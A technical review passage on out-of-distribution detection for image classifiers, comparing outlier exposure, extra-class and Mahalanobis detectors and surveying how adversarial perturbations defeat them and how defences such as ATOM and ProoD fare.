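The good outlier set may also work partly because its images are similar in style to the in-distribution images. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images share a source and a format, so the network could hardly distinguish them without using their content. The measures do not separate this advantage from the benefit of good coverage.

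The extra class leads the Mahalanobis detector only when the average includes the source of its training outliers. Over five OOD sets, one of them CIFAR-100, the extra class trained on CIFAR-100 rejected 85.1% of images and the Mahalanobis detector 80.7%, with nearly equal false-alarm rates. Without CIFAR-100, the averages are 84.8% for the extra class and 90.2% for the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage, because Abbasi and colleagues tuned it on 1,000 images from each OOD set.

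For a classifier of house numbers, CIFAR-100 was again the best set, and the extra class rejected 99.9% of OOD images, compared with 47.2% with iSUN outliers. The measures were less helpful for a classifier of city sounds. The best set for that classifier contained other environmental sounds, but the resulting network rejected only 35% of spoken commands and 44% of acoustic scene recordings.

### Size and source

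A larger outlier set is not necessarily better. Wang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with OE, using either 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images, with CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes removed, or the 15 million photographs in YFCC-15M. The table shows AUROC in percent, with the largest logit as the score.

| OOD images | No outliers | 300,000 pictures | YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 94.5 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
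| Textures | 91.5 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| LSUN, cropped | 96.9 | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| LSUN, resized | 96.1 | 98.5 | 94.5 |
| iSUN | 95.5 | 98.6 | 94.6 |
| Places365 | 91.6 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| Average of the six | 94.4 | 98.6 | 97.6 |
| Four unseen CIFAR-10 classes | 92.5 | 96.3 | 90.4 |

The smaller set has the higher average only because of iSUN and the resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD v1.5 excludes for their artifacts. On the other four OOD sets, YFCC-15M averages 99.1%, compared with 98.6% for the smaller set.

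The last row is stronger evidence that source matters. There, the classifier knew six CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject the other four. Compared with training without outliers, the 300,000 pictures, which come from the same collection as CIFAR-10, improved detection by almost four points, while the 15 million photographs made it worse. But the two sets differ in both size and source, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

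*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) varies only the amount of training outliers, which are objects that a generative model paints into street scenes. Training with a quarter of them gave most of the improvement in detecting unfamiliar objects, with no measurable loss of performance on known ones.

Wang and colleagues explain their results by how close the training outliers are to the test images. They measured the average distance in feature space from each OOD test image to its nearest training outliers, and AUROC fell as this distance grew. But they found no clear relationship when they fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC-15M as outliers, possibly because CLIP's training data already included those photographs.

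Close outliers are harder to find for larger or more specialised tasks. For a classifier of bird species, AUROC on the easier group of unseen species fell from 88.3% without training outliers to 79.2% with outliers from Places and 75.2% with outliers from YFCC-15M.

The same outliers can also give very different results when the training differs. In the supplement by Wang and colleagues, OE with the 300,000 pictures averaged only 88.0% on the six CIFAR-10 tests with the original OE training settings. That is more than ten points below the result in the table, a much larger difference than the one between the two outlier sets. For CIFAR-100, the 300,000 pictures raised the average AUROC of maximum softmax by less than a point. Detection of house numbers improved by ten points, but detection of LSUN scenes got worse.

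### Overlap between training and test outliers

If the test contains categories that the network already saw as outliers, part of the score measures ordinary recognition. AUROC is an average over OOD images, so the effect is easy to calculate. If a share a of the OOD test images belongs to categories from training, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{seen}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{new}}$$

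A detector with an AUROC of 99% on outlier categories seen in training and 75% on new ones scores 87% if the test contains equal numbers of each. This combined score is a poor measure of performance on either group. The DAC's training outliers, which came from Tiny Images, probably overlapped somewhat with its test outliers.

Drawing training and test outliers from the same dataset can inflate the score even when their categories differ, because the network can learn the look of the dataset. To prevent this in time-series tests, *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses only near-OOD outliers to train detectors that will be tested on far-OOD data, and vice versa.

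Overlap can also enter through pre-training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues tested 54 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet. AUROC was much higher for the strongest networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, although their accuracy on known classes hardly differed from that of similar networks.

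In the street-scene study, 20 of the 90 categories of training outliers also occurred in the test sets. To test whether the result depended on this overlap, the researchers removed those 20 and, as a control, removed 20 others that occurred in no test set, such as lamps and printers. They attribute the resulting loss of performance to less variety among the outliers, not to the missing overlap.

### What outlier exposure costs

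Li and colleagues also found that OE lowered classifiers' accuracy on shifted images of known classes by over 10%. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without OE, using the OpenOOD v1.5 outlier set, TIN-597. The shifted images were photos of matching classes from STL-10 and CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise.

Their explanation is that OE trains the network to be unsure about a large and varied set of images, and this uncertainty spreads to unusual pictures of known classes. Style may also contribute, since STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as the outliers do, and the network may have learned to be unsure about anything that looks like an ImageNet picture. Style would not explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures.

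Li and colleagues found that OE improved detection on most of the OOD sets they tried but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in TIN-597. They also found that it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. But the CIFAR-10 classifier that Wang and colleagues trained with YFCC-15M was as accurate as their ordinary one, at 95.5%.

Neither the loss on shifted images nor the failure on MNIST has been shown for an extra class. The comparison of the 300,000 pictures with YFCC-15M also concerns only OE. An extra class might preserve accuracy better because it does not push the known classes towards equal probabilities. But the classifier could also assign the blurred truck to the extra class, leaving the user without a label.

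The paper's only experiment with an extra class was very small, with keyboard and porcupine as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the training outliers. The network classified bottles and cans as outliers but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Any practical outlier set would be much broader than these two categories. The nearly perfect extra class in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* was trained on far more varied outliers, though its task was also easier.

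### A new distribution or a likely mistake?

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that most detectors measure the wrong thing. A distance-based detector measures how unusual an image's features are, and a softmax score measures the network's uncertainty about which known class to choose. Neither directly measures whether the image comes from another distribution.

A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks did not need to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, so the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7% on dogs. On ImageNet, networks often had low confidence on familiar photographs that show several objects. When only these photographs were used as the familiar images, softmax-type scores had an AUROC of about 60% against ImageNet-OOD.

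Larger networks reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 network, a linear classifier trained on labelled ID and OOD examples fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The researchers call this error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, but the experiment shows a limit only for linear classifiers. A more flexible classifier might do better.

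The argument applies less directly to an extra class, which does learn to separate two distributions. Li and colleagues call it the most natural way to fix the mismatch, but they object that the training outliers must represent what the detector will meet, and in applications such as autonomous driving the surprises differ each time. Thulasidasan and colleagues had already argued that varied training outliers help detect unfamiliar ones in practice. The CIFAR results support this claim better than the ImageNet results do.

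No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared. *Position* (November 2026) repeats the criticism with approval and uses it as part of an argument for a more unified way to describe distribution shift.

Even a perfect detector of new distributions would not always give users what they need. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the distribution of its images changes, but a good classifier may still label them correctly. In such cases, Li and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that keeps working to a detector that flags the change.

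In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a detector tested on radar images flagged most of one dataset as outliers, although the classifier still labelled those images with high accuracy. The detector flagged fewer images in another dataset, but the classifier made more mistakes there. The paper concludes that its detector is a poor predictor of which data the classifier can label accurately.

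Wang and colleagues had proposed a measure that takes both goals into account, outlier-aware accuracy. It counts two kinds of correct decision, accepting an image and labelling it correctly, and rejecting an OOD image that the classifier would have mislabelled:

$$\text{OAA} = \frac{\text{accepted and correctly labelled} + \text{rejected OOD images with a wrong label}}{\text{all test images}}$$

Under one measure, a detector gets no credit for rejecting an input that the classifier would have labelled correctly, such as a drawing of a dog that it would have called a dog. With maximum softmax as the score, ordinary training reached 0.66 on this measure and outlier exposure with YFCC-15M reached 0.62, averaged over all thresholds. That average includes many thresholds that nobody would use, and the measure has not been applied to an extra class.

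## Does the separation survive adversarial perturbation?

The separation mostly does not survive. The results so far come from images not altered to deceive the detector. Small perturbations chosen to deceive it make the Mahalanobis detector, OE and ordinary extra-class detectors fail almost completely. Several defences have also turned out to be much weaker than their first tests suggested.

Researchers limit a perturbation with a budget, the largest change allowed to any colour value in the image. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 1/255 allows a change of one step and 8/255 a change of eight, which people hardly notice. Within such a budget, there are two different tests:

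- The first starts with a familiar image and perturbs it so that the classifier mislabels it. The detector should flag the result. The perturbation targets the classifier and ignores the detector.
- The second starts with an OOD image and perturbs it so that it looks familiar to the detector. Here the detector itself is the target.

Good results on the first test do not imply good results on the second.

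### Perturbed images that fool the classifier

Lee and colleagues ran the first test on the full Mahalanobis detector. They tuned it either on images from the attack being tested or only on images from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest of the four attacks. On FGSM images, its AUROC with a ResNet was above 99.5% for all three datasets. The table shows its AUROC, in percent, on the other three attacks, first with same-attack tuning and then with FGSM tuning.

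| Known classes | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.6 / 98.9 | 91.6 / 78.1 | 95.8 / 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 / 96.4 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 91.8 / 91.0 |
| SVHN | 97.2 / 95.4 | 95.7 / 72.2 | 92.2 / 86.7 |

The detector performed well on most attacks that were not used to tune it. DeepFool was the main exception, with a drop of more than 23 points on SVHN. With a DenseNet, no drop exceeded two points.

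The results are very different when tuning involves no perturbed images. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) tuned the Mahalanobis detector on ID images and ordinary outliers, then perturbed CIFAR images with a budget of 1/255 to fool the classifier. At a threshold that flagged 5% of unaltered CIFAR images, the detector flagged only 7% of perturbed CIFAR-10 images and 4% of perturbed CIFAR-100 images. None of the nine detectors they tried flagged more than 13%.

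Chen and colleagues think a detector should not flag a slightly altered picture of a truck, because it still shows a truck. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats flags on such images as false alarms. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) consider an image in-distribution if the perturbation resembles camera noise, but say that other perturbations may make it so unusual that it should arguably count as OOD. Whether or not the image counts as OOD, a flag is useful to someone who mainly wants to know when a label is wrong.

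### Perturbed OOD images that look familiar

Chen and colleagues also attacked the detectors, perturbing OOD images to look ID and ID images to look OOD. A perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC from 88.5% to 32.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.9% to 17.9% on CIFAR-100. OE's fell from 98.5% to 25.1% and from 87.7% to 2.9%, respectively. The attack was less effective against detectors for a traffic-sign classifier, where the Mahalanobis detector still had an AUROC of 70.5% and OE 96.1%, perhaps because traffic signs differ so clearly from the OOD images.

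The same group tested extra-class detectors in a second paper, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020). This time they perturbed only the OOD images, but with a budget of 8/255. The table shows AUROC in percent for a DenseNet, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, perturbed | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 91.8 | 13.8 | 76.1 | 2.3 |
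| Mahalanobis | 90.3 | 12.5 | 87.9 | 15.9 |
| OE | 98.8 | 0.3 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
| Several extra classes (Mohseni and colleagues) | 99.0 | 1.0 | 91.2 | 0.4 |

OE's figure of 0.3% means that its ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images is almost completely reversed. The Mahalanobis detector's figures are higher but of little practical use, because at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 95% of the perturbed unfamiliar images.

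Chen and colleagues also tested ordinary damage such as noise and blur. They made 75 damaged versions of each OOD image and kept the one the detector scored as most in-distribution. For CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 92% of these images, the detector with several extra classes 62% and OE 56%. For CIFAR-100, all three accepted at least 95%. Choosing the worst of 75 versions is a severe test, but it requires access only to the detector's output.

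### How ATOM chooses its outliers

ATOM, short for adversarial training with informative outlier mining, is an extra-class detector designed to resist such perturbations. It combines two changes to the usual training. The first is a search for useful outliers, because most pictures in a large collection soon become too easy to teach the network anything. For the CIFAR sets, each training epoch has four steps:

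1. Draw 400,000 random pictures from Tiny Images.
2. Compute the extra-class probability of each with the current network.
3. Sort the pictures from the lowest probability to the highest, so that those the network finds hardest come first.
4. Skip a share q of the list and train on the next 100,000 pictures.

ATOM ranks outliers by difficulty and skips the hardest fraction, q. For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125, so it skips the 50,000 hardest images and uses the next 100,000. For CIFAR-100, q is 0.5, so it skips the hardest half. Chen and colleagues chose these values using held-out images from Tiny Images. They had removed exact CIFAR images from the collection, but near-duplicates remained and ranked among the hardest. When they used cropped ImageNet images, which included far fewer near-duplicates, q = 0 worked best.

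In a simplified model where familiar data follow a d-dimensional Gaussian and γ measures the margin between familiar and OOD data, a robust detector needs roughly d/γ² familiar examples without outliers and d/γ⁴ with mined outliers. Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000 and γ² = 10, the number falls from 1,000 to 100. This reduction requires a large supply of outliers, and real images are much less regular than a Gaussian.

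### What adversarial training adds

ATOM's second change is adversarial training, which uses perturbed outliers as training examples. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log p_{K+1}(x')\Big]$$

where ε is the budget. The second term considers the version of each outlier, within the budget, that looks least like an outlier to the network. In practice, ATOM finds this version only approximately, and it leaves half of the outliers in each batch unaltered to preserve performance on clean images.

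Chen and colleagues tested each change separately. The figures are again AUROCs in percent, with a budget of 8/255.

| Extra-class training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, perturbed | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining only | 99.3 | 1.2 | 92.6 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial training only | 99.1 | 68.6 | 89.6 | 58.8 |
| Both (ATOM) | 99.2 | 88.9 | 93.1 | 88.0 |

None of these papers tested the DAC. The closest available evidence is the mining-only network in the first row, which uses the same extra-class loss and score but with mined outliers instead of random ones. It has no resistance to adversarial perturbation. Mining does help with ordinary damage. On CIFAR-10, the mining-only network accepted 31% of the worst damaged images, not much more than ATOM's 25%, but on CIFAR-100 both accepted more than 90%.

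Adversarial training does not always work, however. ROWL, an earlier extra-class method, perturbs both familiar images and outliers during training, but in the same CIFAR-10 test it accepted 99.98% of the perturbed OOD images. Its AUROC was 49.5%, far above OE's 0.3%, but the difference is misleading because ROWL gives only a yes or no. The AUROC of such a detector is the average of the share of familiar images it accepts (99.0% for ROWL) and the share of OOD images it catches (0.02%).

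The main drawback in these experiments was computing time. Training took about 21 hours for ATOM, 5 for OE and 2.5 for an ordinary classifier. ATOM was at least as accurate as the ordinary network on the known classes, with 95.2% against 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% for both on CIFAR-100.

### Stronger tests of the defences

This kind of test cannot prove that a detector is robust, because a better search might find a perturbation that fools it. ATOM's results fell when other researchers searched more thoroughly. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues repeated the test with the same budget in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), and Meinke and colleagues tested the original ATOM models with a budget of 0.01, less than a third as large. The table shows ATOM's AUROC on perturbed OOD images, in percent.

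| Test | Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, main test | 8/255 | 88.9 | 88.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, stronger test | 8/255 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 8/255 | 44.7 | 72.8 |
| Meinke and colleagues, range over four OOD sets | 0.01 | 8.6–40.0 | 0.2–15.0 |

The OOD sets differ between papers, but this can hardly explain such large drops with a smaller budget. ATOM's reported robustness was mostly due to a weak test.

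Adversarial training on outliers can still help. Meinke and colleagues also tested ACET, a method from Hein and colleagues that uses no extra class and trains the classifier to have low confidence on perturbed outliers. One CIFAR-10 model that Chen's group had trained this way kept AUROCs between 80% and 98%, although its accuracy was only 91.5%. The CIFAR-100 version had AUROCs of at most 2.1%.

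When Meinke and colleagues retrained ATOM with OpenImages outliers, the CIFAR-100 version reached an AUROC of 50% to 81% on perturbed images, but its accuracy was 68.3%, nine points below an ordinary network's. The CIFAR-10 version had an AUROC of 78.3% on clean CIFAR-100 images. A network with a plain extra class trained on OpenImages scored 78.0% in experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, so the weakness on near-OOD images probably comes from the extra class and its outliers, not from the adversarial training.

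Defending against perturbed ID images as well as perturbed outliers is harder. ALOE, proposed by Chen and colleagues, trains on both, with uniform targets for the outliers. They measured an AUROC of 91.3% on CIFAR-10 when they perturbed both groups with a budget of 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured 28.7% with a budget of 8/255.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested OpenMax and the Mahalanobis detector on a ViT and then on a classifier trained with HAT, a form of adversarial training that uses no outliers. Their own defence, ATD, is a separate network that learns to distinguish familiar images from outliers using the features of a HAT classifier. It trains on perturbed familiar images, perturbed food photographs as outliers, and artificial outlier features from a generator. All figures are AUROCs in percent with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

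| Network and score | CIFAR-10, OOD perturbed | CIFAR-10, both perturbed | CIFAR-100, OOD perturbed | CIFAR-100, both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 49.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
| ViT, OpenMax | 29.1 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 0.1 |
| HAT, Mahalanobis | 58.6 | 36.9 | 60.3 | 36.3 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 64.8 | 41.5 | 46.2 | 26.3 |
| ATD | 86.2 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

OpenMax can reject fooling images, but this does not protect it against perturbations aimed at OpenMax itself. Adversarially training the classifier improves both scores, but not enough to make them reliable. ATD does best and keeps a clean AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-10, though ATOM's history is a reason to be cautious about results reported only by a method's inventors.

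The two tests need separate names because they can give very different results. In the same paper, OSAD, an earlier defence, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the perturbations targeted the classifier and 54.4% when they targeted the detector.

### Guaranteed detection

Some methods avoid the problem of weak tests by calculating a limit on the score that no perturbation within the budget can exceed. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every activation through the network. If one activation lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus three times the second must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Repeating this for every layer gives a limit on the final score.

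GOOD, from *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), trains a classifier to keep an upper limit on its confidence low around outliers. Its guarantees extend to kinds of OOD images not seen in training. But the limits become too loose in deep networks, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 90%.

Meinke and colleagues solved the accuracy problem with ProoD, which combines an ordinary deep classifier with a small, separate network that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is ID. If r_k(x) is the classifier's probability for class k, the combined output is

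$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,r_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

This has the same form as the output of an ideally trained OE model. Because r_k(x) cannot exceed 1, a limit on q also limits the confidence:

$$\max_k p_k(x) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,q(x)$$

With ten classes, if no perturbation within the budget can raise q above 0.3, none can raise the confidence above 0.37. Only the small network needs a guarantee, so the classifier can be any depth. ProoD was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, about the same as an ordinary network.

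The guaranteed AUROC is a lower limit on the AUROC after any perturbation of the OOD images within a budget of 0.01. Both columns are in percent.

| Known classes | OOD images | Clean AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.5 | 19.7 |
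| CIFAR-100 | LSUN classrooms | 100.0 | 22.5 |

These guarantees are weak, with only two of the six values above the chance level of 50%. The guarantees were stronger for a classifier of nine animal groups from ImageNet, at 53% to 67%.

At a practical threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR images, ProoD guarantees detection of at most 0.1% of the OOD images. For CIFAR-10, the small network alone guarantees detection of 13% to 15% of the images in the three photographic OOD sets, but its clean AUROC on those sets is only 63% to 78%.

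ProoD also fixes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved ordinary ReLU networks have far from the data. The last layer of its small network has only negative weights. As an input moves away from the data in almost any direction, the activations feeding that layer grow, so q tends to 0 and the prediction becomes uniform.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) extends robustness guarantees to standard detectors. These guarantees hold when the overall size of the perturbation is limited, while ProoD's hold when the change to each colour value is limited, so the two are not directly comparable.

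### The position in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat robust OOD detection as an open problem. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* called the robustness of OOD detectors "insufficiently explored" in August 2025 and proposed a defence for both clean and perturbed images. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* proposed another defence in May 2026.

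The tests by Chen et al., Meinke et al. and Azizmalayeri et al. predate Mahalanobis++, MahaVar and BBAS, so they do not measure how well these newer detectors withstand adversarial perturbation. The newer detectors still compute their scores from a network's activations, and none adds adversarial training, so their better results on clean images are no reason to expect robustness.
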